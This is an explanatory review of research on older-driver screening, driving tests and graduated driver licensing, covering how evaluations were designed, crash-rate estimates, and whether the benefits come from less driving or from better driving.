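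Yet in *An analysis of changes in mobility and safety of older drivers*, Keall and Woodbury (2014) found no change in road injuries across the whole population when the government introduced the test or when it dropped it. Only about 5 per cent of applicants failed. If those people had a third more crashes than everyone else, keeping them all off the road would have removed about 6.5 per cent of the group's crashes, compared with 5 per cent if the same number of applicants had been banned at random. People who failed or gave up probably also drove less than average. Keall and Woodbury acknowledge that their data could have missed an effect of this size, so the result rules out only a large benefit.

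*Driving licences and medical screening in old age* (Siren and Haustein, 2015) reviewed two decades of evaluations and found no evidence that general age-based screening makes roads safer. Illinois stopped requiring a road test from drivers aged 69 to 74 and made drivers over 80 take it more often, and neither change had a visible effect on crashes. Sydney required a medical assessment and a road test at 80, but its older drivers crashed more, both per licence and per hour of driving, than those in Melbourne, which had no age-based screening. Finland required a medical check from age 70, but its older drivers were no safer than those in Sweden, which had no such requirement.

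Comparisons between places are weak evidence on their own, since Sydney and Melbourne differ in many ways besides licensing. Another Australian study in the review suggests why screening might fail. Older people in states with compulsory medical testing were 1.5 to 2.2 times as likely to say they had stopped driving as those in states without it. Those who still drove were about as likely to have poor eyesight or cognitive impairment as drivers in the other states. The requirement seems to have discouraged older people from driving without singling out those who were unfit to drive.

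One exception is Florida, where the death rate of drivers over 80 fell after the state introduced an eyesight test for them in 2004, while the state's overall rate rose. Neighbouring states saw no similar fall. But a comparison of American states that separated the effects of eye tests and in-person renewal found a benefit only from in-person renewal, and only for drivers aged 85 and over.

### Injuries among people who stop driving

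People who lose a licence still have to get around. Denmark added a cognitive test to its medical check for older drivers in 2006. Siren and Meng compared fatal accidents before and after, and found no fall in the number involving older drivers. But more older people died while walking or cycling, and there was no such rise among younger people. Siren and Haustein suggest that some older people had swapped their cars for riskier ways of travelling. (Siren worked on both papers.)

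Ichikawa, Inada and Nakahara's *Increased traffic injuries among older unprotected road users* argues that a simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. It uses a stronger method to study Japan, which introduced a cognitive test for drivers aged 75 and over in 2009. It tracks the monthly ratio of injuries among pedestrians and cyclists of that age to injuries among people aged 70 to 74, who didn't take the test. The ratio rose for women aged 75 to 84 while the test was being phased in. For men aged 80 and over and women aged 85 and over, it rose only after every driver had been through the test, which makes their increase harder to attribute to the test.

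Under the 2009 rule, a driver with a bad result had to see a doctor only after also committing a traffic offence. Since 2017, anyone whose result suggests dementia has had to see a doctor before renewing. This stricter rule seems to have prevented crashes. The Hospitalist reports an estimated 3,670 fewer collisions among drivers aged 75 and over (2,104 to 5,125), but 959 more injuries to pedestrians and cyclists (24 to 1,834). Collisions fell among men but not women. The researchers think this is because men gave up their licences or drove less, according to the University of Tsukuba's *Cognitive Screening for Older Drivers Improves Motor Safety*. The extra injuries offset part of the gain, but one figure can't be subtracted from the other because the first counts collisions and the second counts injuries.

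The benefit of screening to the drivers themselves may also be tiny. *Systematic screening for unsafe driving due to medical conditions* cites an analysis estimating that screening older drivers for dementia every five years would add less than a day of life.

### What makes a test informative

The hazard tests seem most likely to measure something that matters, because avoiding danger depends largely on anticipating it. Knowledge of the rules looks less useful. Siren and Haustein describe a comparison of all 50 American states that found no significant benefit from adding a knowledge test when older drivers renewed their licences. This is a reason to doubt that an online exam is a good way to certify agent operators.

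A test should also resemble the real task. British learners used to follow an examiner's directions throughout the road test. In 2010 the government began making them find their own way for part of it, for example by following road signs, so that they would practise driving independently before the test. Learners found such exercises relevant to the driving they would do later, but when Helman and colleagues wrote, nobody had measured the effect on crashes.

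A hazard perception test should also be hard to pass by cramming, although preparation does no harm if it builds the skill itself. In Britain, preparation is probably part cramming and part skill-building. The government replaced its filmed clips with computer-generated ones in 2015, but nobody checked whether the new clips still worked for another ten years. In *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, Helman, Weekley and Marino (2025) tested 105 experienced drivers and 73 learners. The experienced drivers averaged 55.6 out of 100 and the learners 48.3, so the scores do reflect experience. But learners did better on two of the 18 hazards, and the researchers speculate that for one of these, learners recognised a pattern from their practice materials. Nobody has yet compared scores on the new clips with drivers' crashes.

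The people a test keeps off the road are the hardest to study. About 5 per cent of Ohio's applicants, and 16 per cent of those aged 21 to 24, had no licence by the end of the study. They may have been far more dangerous than anyone who passed, in which case the test prevents more crashes than its weak predictions suggest. Or they may have been ordinary drivers who couldn't afford more lessons, since applicants from the poorest neighbourhoods were the most likely to remain unlicensed. Comparing people who narrowly failed with people who narrowly passed would help, but most people who narrowly fail soon pass.

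## How much do graduated licences reduce crashes?

Unlike a driving test alone, graduated driver licensing (GDL) limits what people may do after they pass. The systematic reviews of GDL contain no randomised trials, as *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* notes, because a licensing law applies to every new teenage driver in a state at once. Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the law.

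### Evaluating a law without a trial

The simplest method is to compare crashes before and after the law. *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, the Cochrane review by Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011), works through an example. In the year before one scheme began, 16-year-olds had 387 crashes per 10,000 people. A year after it began, they had 256 per 10,000, a fall of 34 per cent.

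Some of that fall might have happened anyway. In the United States, deaths per head in crashes involving drivers aged 16 to 20 fell by 47.4 per cent between 1996 and 2015, according to *Licensure Provisions, Teen Licensing, and Vehicular Fatalities* (Gilpin, 2018). States were adopting GDL during those years, but cars and roads were changing too. The way police count crashes can also change. In the Cochrane example, the damage threshold for reporting a crash rose from $500 to $1,000, so some minor crashes dropped out of the figures. Many teenagers also rush to get a licence before a stricter law starts, which leaves fewer new drivers the following year. Russell and colleagues therefore left out the year each law took effect, but they warn that short follow-ups can still mislead.

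Older drivers can serve as a comparison group, because a recession or a new reporting rule affects them too. In the example, crashes among people aged 25 and over fell by 13 per cent. The reviewers subtract this from the 34 per cent and attribute a 21 per cent fall to GDL. Subtracting percentages is only an approximation, and dividing one ratio by the other gives 24 per cent. The subtraction probably also explains why the review lists an impossible 110 per cent fall in fatal crashes for one programme. The comparison fails if something else affects only teenagers, such as a new alcohol limit for young drivers. Some studies also used people aged 18 to 24 as the comparison group, which after a few years includes people who went through GDL themselves.

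Researchers can also compare states that have GDL with states that don't, but these comparisons can be badly misleading because the states differ in other ways. In an Australian example, Newstead, Gao and Rampollard (2025), in *Review of Queensland’s Learner Driver Program*, compared new drivers' crash rates in four states, relative to those of experienced drivers. The relative rate in Western Australia, where learners need 50 hours of supervised practice, was four to six times the rate in Victoria and New South Wales, where they need 120. But two studies found no change in crashes when New South Wales raised its own requirement from 50 hours to 120 in 2007, according to Moore and Morris (2022), in *Shaping the Habits of Teen Drivers*. This suggests that the extra practice doesn't explain the gap between the states. Newstead and colleagues acknowledge that the states' licensing rules differ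 in more than hours of practice.

A method called difference-in-differences combines these comparisons. It takes the change in crashes in states that adopted a law and subtracts the change over the same period in states that didn't. This removes fixed differences between the states, along with any trend they share. It assumes that crashes in the two groups of states would have followed parallel trends without the law, which researchers can partly check by comparing the trends in earlier years.

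Another problem is that American states adopted GDL at different times. A conventional regression partly uses early adopters as a comparison group for late ones. If a law's effect grows over the years, the law is still changing crash rates in the early-adopting states, which biases the estimate. Economists have developed methods that avoid this, but most of the large American comparisons of crash rates predate them.

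Studies also differ in whether they count crashes per head or per licensed driver, much the same choice that researchers disagreed about in the DeKalb study. In studies that reported both, crashes fell less per licensed driver than per head. Crashes per head are the fairer measure to compare with the randomised trials of courses.

### The Cochrane review

Russell and colleagues reviewed 34 studies covering 21 programmes, of which 16 were American, three Canadian, one Australian and one from New Zealand. The studies also included some analyses of more than 40 American states together. In the review's summary, crashes per head among 16-year-olds fell by a median of 15.5 per cent in the first year, after adjustment for older drivers (range 8 to 27 per cent, five studies). Crashes that caused injury fell by a median of 21 per cent (range 2 to 46 per cent, also five studies).

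The body of the review instead gives these figures, 15.5 and 21 per cent, as the medians for later years. Its first-year medians are 11 per cent for all crashes and 27.5 per cent for injury crashes. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion that crashes fell, but it makes the often-quoted 15.5 per cent less exact than it looks.

Unlike the Cochrane review of driver education trials, this review didn't combine its studies into one average, because they were too different. Some programmes had no limit on passengers, and in many the night limit began only at midnight or later. The studies counted different age groups and defined crashes differently, and police enforced the rules to different degrees. *Graduated driver licensing in the Isle of Man* (Kinnear and Wallbank, 2020) reports that no two of the 73 systems in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are identical. A pooled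 average would not have described any scheme in use. A median also has a weakness, because it gives a small study as much weight as a large one.

Many of the studies were weak. Five had no comparison group, and 16 did not use a statistical model to adjust for other influences on crashes. The 17 that did mostly found significant or nearly significant falls in crashes too, though their estimates tended to be more conservative.

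The review's plain-language summary overstates the results when it says that every study had positive findings. In one programme, crashes per licensed 16-year-old rose by 27 per cent in the first year, and another estimate shows a 56 per cent rise in fatal crashes per head. Few 16-year-olds die in any one state in a year, so a large percentage change in deaths can be due to chance. Still, the great majority of the results show crashes falling, and the falls came after the laws, so the reviewers conclude that GDL reduces crashes, though they can't say by how much.

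### Effects at 16, 17 and 18

In the Cochrane review, every study that reported on 16-year-olds separately found a larger fall in crashes for them than for teenagers as a whole. *Graduated driver licensing and motor vehicle crashes involving teenage drivers*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Zhu, Cummings and colleagues in *Injury Prevention*, measured how quickly the effect fades. It pooled studies of crashes causing injury or death in 11 American states and one Canadian province, and used the rate ratio, which is the crash rate per head with graduated licensing divided by the rate without it.

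The table applies their results to a hypothetical population that would have 1,000 such crashes at each age without GDL.

| Age | Crashes without GDL | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) | Crashes with GDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,000 | 0.78 (0.72 to 0.84) | 780 |
| 17 | 1,000 | 0.94 (0.93 to 0.96) | 940 |
| 18 | 1,000 | 1.00 (0.95 to 1.04) | 1,000 |
| All three | 3,000 | | 2,720 |

GDL prevents 280 of the 3,000 crashes, or about 9 per cent over three years, compared with 22 per cent in the first year. Nearly four-fifths of the prevented crashes are at age 16, so the overall benefit would be smaller in places where few 16-year-olds drive. If 16-year-olds had only 500 crashes without GDL, the three-year reduction would be about 7 per cent.

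The figure for 18-year-olds comes from only four studies, and Zhu and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. If crashes at that age rose by 4 per cent, the upper end of the interval, the increase would offset 40 of the 280 prevented crashes. The UNC School of Government's *Does Graduated Licensing Make Teens Safer Drivers or Just Postpone the Risk?* describes a national study that did link stronger laws to somewhat more fatal crashes at 18.

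*Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (Masten, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), a second meta-analysis, done for NHTSA, combined 14 studies and found a flatter pattern across ages. It estimated that graduated licensing reduced crashes by 16 per cent at age 16 and 11 per cent at age 17, with no reliable change at 18 or 19. With 1,000 expected crashes at each age from 16 to 18, these reductions would prevent 270, almost the same total as before. This agreement adds less evidence than two independent results would, because both analyses drew on American state evaluations from roughly the same years and probably share several of them. Their outcome measures also differed slightly, since Masten and colleagues included crashes in which nobody was hurt.

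Masten and colleagues note that most studies of a single state or province found falls of 20 to 40 per cent, while studies covering many states found 6 to 19 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because the multi-state studies counted only fatal crashes. Another likely reason is that multi-state studies include states with weak laws, while researchers may be more likely to study a state individually if it passed a strong law or saw a large fall. The lower range is probably the better guide to what an average American law achieved.

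### A night-time passenger limit in New South Wales

The most convincing evaluation covers a single rule rather than a whole scheme. In July 2007 New South Wales banned most first-year drivers from carrying more than one passenger under 21 between 11 pm and 5 am. Before the ban, only 2.8 per cent of first-year drivers' reported crashes happened on late-night trips with several passengers, but those trips accounted for 18.3 per cent of the deaths in first-year drivers' crashes.

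Moore and Morris linked the licence and crash records of about 874,000 drivers. They compared the change in late-night crashes involving two or more passengers with the change in similar daytime crashes, which the rule didn't cover. Before 2007, both kinds of crash followed similar trends. Afterwards, the late-night crashes fell by 57 per cent relative to the daytime ones, and the deaths and hospital admissions they caused fell by 58 per cent. Using drivers aged 25 to 39 as a further comparison group gave similar results.

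In the same month, New South Wales also raised the practice requirement, banned new drivers from using phones and began suspending first-year drivers caught speeding. Any of these changes could have reduced crashes at night, but late-night crashes in which the driver had at most one passenger didn't fall. If the speeding rule had caused the improvement, those crashes should have fallen too. The passenger limit also didn't change how likely people were to get a licence. Because the limit began on one date for the whole state, the study avoids the problem of comparing early adopters with late ones.

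An ordinary evaluation could easily have missed this result, because a 57 per cent cut in 2.8 per cent of crashes removes only about 1.6 per cent of all first-year drivers' crashes. If deaths in the affected crashes fell by the full 58 per cent, the rule would remove about 11 per cent of all deaths in first-year drivers' crashes. The rule also had wider benefits, including fewer crashes earlier in the evening. Counting these, Moore and Morris estimate that the fall in deaths per teenager was 45 to 90 per cent as large as the fall two American studies had found for stricter GDL systems as a whole.

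Italy has tried a different narrow limit, barring new drivers from powerful cars for a year. Balia, Brau and Nieddu also conclude in *Depowering Risk* that restricting exposure to a specific danger can work where screening and deterrence are hard to sustain.

Economists' comparisons of whole American systems are less favourable, although they also find that the effects depend on age. *Graduated Driver Licensing Laws, Teen Licensure, and Vehicular Fatalities* examined each provision separately and found that only about half had any effect on deaths or on the number of teenagers with licences, and that the effects were negligible beyond age 17.

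### Places where people start driving later

In most American states GDL ends at 18, so the lack of an effect at that age could mean that older teenagers don't benefit or that the limits no longer apply to them. The Australian state of Victoria helps separate these explanations, because nobody there can drive alone before 18. It strengthened its graduated system in 2007 and 2008.

Healy, Imberger and Catchpole (2017), in *The Victorian Graduated Licensing System*, found that the number of drivers aged 18 to 23 in crashes causing injury or death fell by 42.5 per cent over the study period. The number also fell by 29 per cent among drivers aged 35 to 42, so much of the improvement had other causes. Crash rates give a fairer comparison. Among people who got their licences between 18 and 20, the rate of such crashes in the first year fell by 19.2 per cent relative to the rate for fully licensed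 drivers. This is close to the American result for 16-year-olds, which suggests that graduated licensing can also help older teenagers who are starting to drive.

The benefit didn't last. Healy and colleagues found no similar fall in the second or third year of driving, and in the fourth year the crash rate of people who got their licences between 18 and 23 rose by 18.2 per cent. People who got them between 21 and 23 showed no benefit even in the first year, but the full set of limits applied only to those who started younger. The result therefore can't show whether the same limits would help adults. (Imberger worked for VicRoads, the agency that published the evaluation and handled licensing policy.)

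In Queensland, where people can drive alone from 17, the gains look smaller. *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018) compared new drivers with fully licensed drivers aged 25 to 29. New drivers' crash measures improved faster, by about 1.2 to 2.6 per cent a year, but there was limited evidence of fewer deaths and serious injuries. A later analysis by Newstead and colleagues, with data up to 2023, also found that crash rates fell more among drivers on provisional licences than among fully licensed drivers.

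Unexpectedly, crash risk was generally highest in the first year of the second provisional stage, when some of the limits ease. This could mean that drivers face new dangers as the limits lift. But the analysis used six-month periods for the first provisional stage and a full year for the second, so the longer period may explain part of the difference.

### New schemes in 2026

Northern Ireland began the United Kingdom's first graduated scheme on 1 October 2026. According to the Department for Infrastructure's *Green light for Graduated Driver Licensing from October* (2026), new learners of any age must wait six months before taking the driving test and complete a training programme recorded in a logbook. They must display an R plate on the car for two years after passing. Drivers under 24 also face limits on carrying passengers between 11 pm and 6 am, with an exemption for immediate family.

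The government argues that young drivers cause a large share of the harm. In 2024, collisions caused by drivers aged 17 to 23 killed or seriously injured 164 people, according to 4ni's *Countdown Continues To Graduated Driver Licensing* (2026). The night-time rule resembles the one in New South Wales, which is encouraging, but two months is far too short to judge it.

The scheme will be hard to evaluate even with more time. People who were already learning can avoid the new rules by passing their test by 31 March 2027, which encourages a rush for licences. The scheme also removes the 45 mph speed limit that used to apply to learners and newly qualified drivers, while adding other restrictions. The numbers are also small. Chance alone would typically move a count of 164 up or down by 13 or more from one year to the next, about the size of an 8 per cent effect. Researchers will probably need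 several years of data, with Great Britain as the comparison.

New Zealand is revising a much older scheme. From January 2027 it will drop the test for a full licence and double the learner period for people under 25 to 12 months, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Changes to getting a driver licence* (2026). These learners can shorten the period to six months by logging enough practice or taking a driving course. Allowing a shorter period for taking a course looks unwise given the driver education trials.

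Forecasts for new schemes can also be too high. For the Isle of Man, Kinnear and Wallbank suggested that graduated licensing could cut collisions involving drivers aged 16 to 24 by 20 to 40 per cent, or 34 to 68 a year. That range comes from places where people start driving at 16, and it mostly describes the youngest drivers. Many drivers aged 16 to 24 have held a licence for years, so the restrictions would no longer apply to them. Kinnear and Wallbank acknowledge that they had no data on how long the drivers in those collisions had held their licences.

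### Comparison with the evidence on courses

The evidence on courses includes randomised trials, so it is stronger than the evidence for GDL by the usual ranking of research designs. But GDL studies largely avoid the self-selection that makes observational studies of courses, such as Nebraska's, hard to trust, because a GDL law covers cautious and reckless teenagers alike. The exceptions are teenagers who hurry to get a licence before the law starts or put off driving until it no longer applies to them.

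Any other explanation for the GDL results would have to account for why crashes fell much more at 16 than at 17, and hardly at all at 18, in many states whose laws began on different dates. Safer cars or a recession would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Selective publication of favourable results could exaggerate the average effect, but it would not easily explain why the effect depends so much on age.

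The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Both meta-analyses and most of the better multi-state studies estimate that crashes per head fall by 10 to 25 per cent among 16-year-olds in North America. Even a 10 per cent fall is well above the largest reduction consistent with the trials of school courses, which is about 2 per cent.

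## Do graduated licences make better drivers or only less driving?

Crashes per head fall if teenagers drive more safely or if they drive less. The difference matters to anyone copying the scheme elsewhere, because drivers keep their skills after the restrictions end. Graduated licensing could reduce crashes by making people start later, cutting out risky trips such as late-night drives with friends, giving learners supervised practice, and threatening rule-breakers with losing privileges or waiting longer for them.

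### Counting teenagers on the road

Police records show how many teenagers crash, but not how many are on the road at a given hour. In *Behavioral impact of graduated driver licensing on teenage driving risk and exposure*, Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway (2010) got round this by studying two-car crashes in 12 American states from 1990 to 2005. If fewer teenagers drive, crashes between two teenagers should fall faster than crashes between a teenager and an adult, because they require two teenage drivers rather than one.

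The method has two unknowns. N is the number of teenage drivers on the road for each adult driver, and θ is a teenager's chance of causing a crash divided by an adult's. If drivers meet at random, the three kinds of crash should occur in these proportions:

**two teenagers : teenager and adult : two adults = N²θ : N(1 + θ) : 1**

Suppose there is one teenager for every ten adults (N = 0.1) and teenagers are three times as likely as adults to cause a crash (θ = 3).

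| | Two adults | Teenager and adult | Two teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 400 | 30 |
| Teenagers drive half as much | 1,000 | 200 | 7.5 |
| Teenagers are half as risky | 1,000 | 250 | 15 |

Teenagers crash less in both cases, but the mix of crashes differs, and this allows researchers to tell the two apart.

Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway concluded that GDL reduced crashes among 15- to 17-year-olds by limiting how much they drove, mostly at night, not by improving their driving. They reported in their 2008 working paper that GDL cut the number of teenagers on the road, relative to adults, by 5 per cent in the daytime and 16 per cent between 9 pm and 5 am. Under laws that met the "good" standard of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the night-time fall was 56 per cent. Laws that did not restrict night driving had no clear effect on how many teenagers were driving.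 None of the laws had a statistically significant effect on teenagers' relative risk.

The finding about risk is less secure than the finding about night driving, because teenagers don't meet other drivers at random. In an average state and year, the data contained 88,320 crashes between two adults, 10,074 between a teenager and an adult, and 714 between two teenagers. Given the first two numbers, the formula allows at most 287 crashes between two teenagers, however risky they are. Teenagers evidently meet each other more often than they would by chance, perhaps because they drive to the same schools at the same times. The researchers reduced this problem by analysing each hour separately, and weekends separately from weekdays, and their results hardly changed when they used broader periods. But analysing each hour separately doesn't correct for pupils leaving the same school car park at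 the same time.

Two-car crashes involving a teenager fell by 14 per cent at night under GDL, and by 32 per cent under "good" laws, but did not change significantly in the daytime. This simpler count supports the finding about night driving without assuming that drivers meet at random.

### Does the benefit outlast the limits?

If graduated driver licensing (GDL) teaches people to drive better, they should still be safer after the restrictions end. The 2008 working paper reported that, relative to older drivers, 18- to 20-year-olds who had been through GDL were 25 per cent less risky at night than those who hadn't. It described this result as preliminary, and the published version found no improvement.

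Foss, Masten and Martell (2014), in *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure*, followed new drivers in California and North Carolina for three years from the day they could drive alone. In North Carolina, the share of people licensed to drive alone at 16 who crashed in their first six months fell from 14.1 per cent before graduated driver licensing (GDL) to 12.3 per cent under it, a fall of 13 per cent. Among new drivers aged 25 to 54, whom GDL didn't cover, the share fell by 9 per cent. Over the full three years, the share who crashed fell by about 8 per cent in both groups, so the 16-year-olds' slightly larger early improvement didn't last.

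Foss and colleagues concluded that in California, the benefit of graduated licences to people who started driving at 16 or 17 lasted only a year or two. The benefit in Victoria faded similarly.

These comparisons cover only people with a licence, so they are a fair test of whether GDL produces better drivers, but they leave out any benefit of making people wait to get one.

### The first months of driving alone

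New drivers become safer with or without GDL. The table uses Foss and colleagues' figures for about 307,000 people who got their first licence in North Carolina before GDL took effect. It shows the percentage of drivers who had not yet crashed who then had their first crash in each period.

| Age at first licence | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 25–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.1% | 10.0% | 6.8% |
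| 18 | 13.1% | 8.7% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 10.3% | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| 25–54 | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Age and experience normally rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. Comparing people who started driving at different ages makes it possible. Among drivers with the same experience (each column), the older ones crashed less. Drivers who started at the same age (each row) crashed less as time passed, even if they started after 25.

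Among drivers aged about 18, two years of driving experience also went with about half the risk of a first crash. Over the next six months, 6.8 per cent of those who had started at 16 had their first crash, compared with 13.1 per cent of those who had just got a licence.

That probably exaggerates how much people learn. The most dangerous drivers tend to crash early and aren't counted after their first crash, so the remaining group is safer. People also choose when to get a licence, and Foss and colleagues caution that those who start young differ from late starters in many ways besides age. None of these figures is adjusted for miles driven.

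*Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* cites evidence that age and experience affect crash risk independently, and that experience may matter more. It also says nobody is sure which changes in behaviour make new drivers safer. According to *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training for reducing crash risk*, crash risk typically peaks in the first two or three months and reaches adult levels after 18 months to two years. The North Carolina figures suggest slower improvement, since people who started at 16 still crashed nearly twice as often in months 25 to 30 as new drivers aged 25 to 54.

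*Learning to Drive Safely* describes crash rates that are low while learners drive with a supervising adult, peak just after licensing, fall rapidly for about six months and then fall more slowly. The low rate among learners partly reflects the skill of the supervisor. The supervisor may choose an easy route, point out a cyclist or tell the learner to slow down, and a new driver alone has to do all of this.

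New drivers therefore need a lot of independent driving to become safe, but the more they drive while inexperienced, the more danger they face. The RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, calls this the "young driver problem". The same problem would arise in any activity that people can learn only by doing it alone. Supervision can keep learners safe while it lasts, but they may still have much to learn when it ends.

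### Which rules reduce fatal crashes?

*Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* (McCartt et al., 2010) tried to separate the effects of individual licensing rules by comparing American state laws between 1996 and 2007. Fatal crash rates among 15- to 17-year-olds were 30 per cent lower under laws rated "good" than under laws rated "poor". Rates were also lower where laws made teenagers wait longer for a learner's permit or licence, set stricter limits on night driving, or allowed no more than one teenage passenger.

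*National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems and Graduated Driver Licensing Program Core Components* (Masten, 2011) used fatal crashes from 1986 to 2007 and estimated the effects separately for each age. The table shows some of the rate ratios. A ratio of 0.80 means 20 per cent fewer drivers in fatal crashes per head. Results in bold are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Rule | Age 16 | Age 17 | Age 18 | Age 19 |
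|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner period of 9–12 months | **0.74** | **0.83** | 0.85 | 1.07 |
| Driving alone, with limits, from 16½–17 | **0.77** | 1.03 | 1.26 | **0.73** |
| Night limit starting by 10 pm | **0.81** | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.14 |
| At most one teenage passenger for 6 months or more | **0.80** | **0.88** | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 50–60 hours of supervised practice | 1.02 | 1.05 | **1.20** | **1.16** |

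The broad pattern is believable, but some individual figures aren't. It is hard to see why a later start would raise fatal crashes by 26 per cent at 18 and then cut them by 27 per cent at 19. States usually introduced several rules together, which makes it easy to mistake one rule's effect for another's in a statistical model.

### Starting later

Crashes fall partly because there are fewer 16-year-old drivers. Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway's working paper describes earlier research in which crashes per 16-year-old fell by up to 30 per cent, at least half of it because a smaller share of teenagers had licences.

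A short delay does little to make the eventual driver safer. Before North Carolina introduced graduated licences, people who waited until 18 were almost as likely to crash in their first six months as those who started at 16. Waiting longer made more difference, and 8.2 per cent of those who started between 21 and 24 crashed in their first six months. Making 16-year-olds wait helps mainly by keeping them from driving alone in the meantime.

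A waiting period in another activity would likewise prevent any harm beginners would have done during the wait, but they would be no better at the activity afterwards unless they matured or practised in the meantime.

### Fewer risky trips

The strongest evidence that restricting risky trips reduces crashes still comes from New South Wales, where a rule on late-night passengers cut the crashes it targeted by 57 per cent. Masten also found that a limit of one teenage passenger was associated with 20 per cent fewer drivers in fatal crashes at age 16 and 12 per cent fewer at 17, but with no difference at 18 or 19, when the limit had usually ended. Among night limits, only those that started by 10 pm had a clear effect at 16.

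In *Graduated driver licensing program component calibrations and their association with fatal crash involvement*, Masten, Foss and Marshall (2013) describe the support for a one-passenger limit as compelling and the support for early night limits as mixed. Oddly, they found no reliable benefit from banning teenage passengers altogether. Teenagers may be more willing to obey a one-passenger limit because it seems reasonable, and a total ban might put more cars on the road, since friends who would have shared one car must each drive. But McCartt and colleagues found that total bans worked better than one-passenger limits, according to Masten, Foss and Marshall.

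A limit like this works best when much of the harm comes from a few situations that a rule can describe, such as driving with friends after 11 pm. But its direct effect ends when the limit is lifted. The driver then faces the same danger, and will be safer only if getting older or practising in other situations has helped.

### Supervised practice

Neither national study found that states requiring more supervised practice had fewer crashes, though they should if practice makes people safer. McCartt and colleagues found no independent link between required hours and fatal crashes, and Masten found no hours requirement that reliably reduced them at any age. Crashes also did not change when New South Wales raised its requirement.

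Masten found more fatal crashes among drivers aged 18 and 19 in states that required 50 to 60 hours of practice. To check whether something else had made roads in those states more dangerous, Masten repeated the analysis for drivers aged 40 to 59 and found no clear increase. The result remains unexplained, since practice at 16 is unlikely to cause fatal crashes at 18 or 19.

These studies measure what the law requires, which may differ greatly from what families do. Parents usually certify the hours themselves, and some admit to ignoring the requirement. Masten suggests that parents may give their children as much practice as they think necessary, regardless of the law. If so, the studies show that requiring hours doesn't work, but they can't show whether practice itself is effective.

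Studies disagree about the effect of a longer learner period. Masten found that a period of 9 to 12 months was associated with 26 per cent fewer 16-year-old drivers in fatal crashes. McCartt and colleagues found no benefit from a longer period after allowing for the delay in licensing it caused, but Masten argues that their analysis missed the effect because it didn't allow for each state's own trend in crashes. In Masten's results the benefit shrinks with age and is gone by 19, which fits delayed driving better than lasting skill. The estimate for 18-year-olds was still 15 per cent lower, which could easily be chance but could also reflect some lasting learning.

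Practice is useful in any activity if the skill carries over to unsupervised work. The driving evidence gives little reason to treat logged hours as proof of skill, especially when the beginner or a relative fills in the log.

### The threat of losing a licence

In Britain, this threat can be studied without the night and passenger limits of GDL. Since 1997, the New Drivers Act has taken away the licence of anyone who collects six penalty points within two years of passing the driving test. TRL's *Novice drivers* (2013) reports that police catch about 10 per cent of new drivers committing an offence in that time, and about 2 per cent lose their licences.

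After the Act began, fewer new drivers had two or more recorded offences, and far fewer reached six penalty points. But TRL's survey found no evidence that the Act had changed how people drove. Fewer 17- and 18-year-olds were getting licences, so collisions in that age group fell even though collisions per licensed driver rose. TRL concluded that any safety benefit came mainly from deterring people from driving.

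TRL expected that extending the two years to three would lead another 3,200 drivers a year to lose their licences and deter 4,200 others from committing further offences. Fewer recorded offences don't guarantee fewer crashes, because drivers may slow down only where they expect a camera, and many crashes come from mistakes that the threat of losing a licence can't prevent.

American GDL schemes use a similar threat by requiring a clean driving record before drivers move to the next stage. Its effect is hard to isolate because it was introduced along with other measures. In any activity, a threat to withdraw privileges can influence only behaviour that people can control and expect someone to notice, and only while they have something to lose.

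### Do fatal crashes rise at 18?

Most American graduated licensing laws end at 18, so a teenager can avoid them by waiting. *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) found signs that this might undo much of the benefit. Under stronger programmes, which limited both night driving and passengers, the rate of fatal crashes per head was 26 per cent lower at 16 but 12 per cent higher at 18 (confidence interval 1 to 23 per cent higher). For ages 16 to 19 together, it was 3 per cent lower (confidence interval 8 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher).

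According to a manuscript of the study in Masten's dissertation, GDL kept an estimated 1,780 drivers aged 16 and 17 out of fatal crashes between 1996 and 2007, but led to an estimated 1,343 more drivers aged 18 and 19 being in them. On these figures, GDL only postponed three-quarters of the fatal crash involvement it removed at 16 and 17.

The three researchers offered two explanations for the rise. Teenagers might wait until 18 to avoid the rules, so more drivers of that age would be complete beginners. Or teenagers who went through GDL might reach 18 with less experience, because the limits had reduced how much they drove.

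Foss and colleagues' later data give some support to the idea that more 18-year-olds were beginners after GDL. In their California sample of one in ten new drivers, about 630 people a month got their first licence at 18 before GDL and about 860 did afterwards, although the total number of new drivers barely changed. In North Carolina, the monthly number at 18 doubled, while the total rose by only 29 per cent. KBIA, a public radio station, reported in its coverage of the 2011 study that the share of California's 16-year-olds getting a licence fell from 27 per cent in 1986 to 14 per cent in 2007. But California's GDL law began in 1998, so it may not explain the whole fall.

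These counts don't show that anyone waited because of GDL. The number of 18-year-olds may have grown, and teenagers may put off driving for other reasons. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* reports a national survey on this question. According to Foss and colleagues, only slightly more than half of the young people got a licence before turning 18, and those who waited rarely gave GDL as a reason.

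The idea that GDL leaves drivers who go through it short of experience looks weaker. If it were right, people who started at 16 under GDL should crash more once they reach 18, but Foss and colleagues' figures for all crashes show the opposite. In California, 4.9 per cent of these drivers had their first crash in months 25 to 30, compared with 5.4 per cent before GDL. In North Carolina, the figures were 6.2 and 6.8 per cent. Fatal crashes could still follow a different pattern, because they more often involve drink or high speed.

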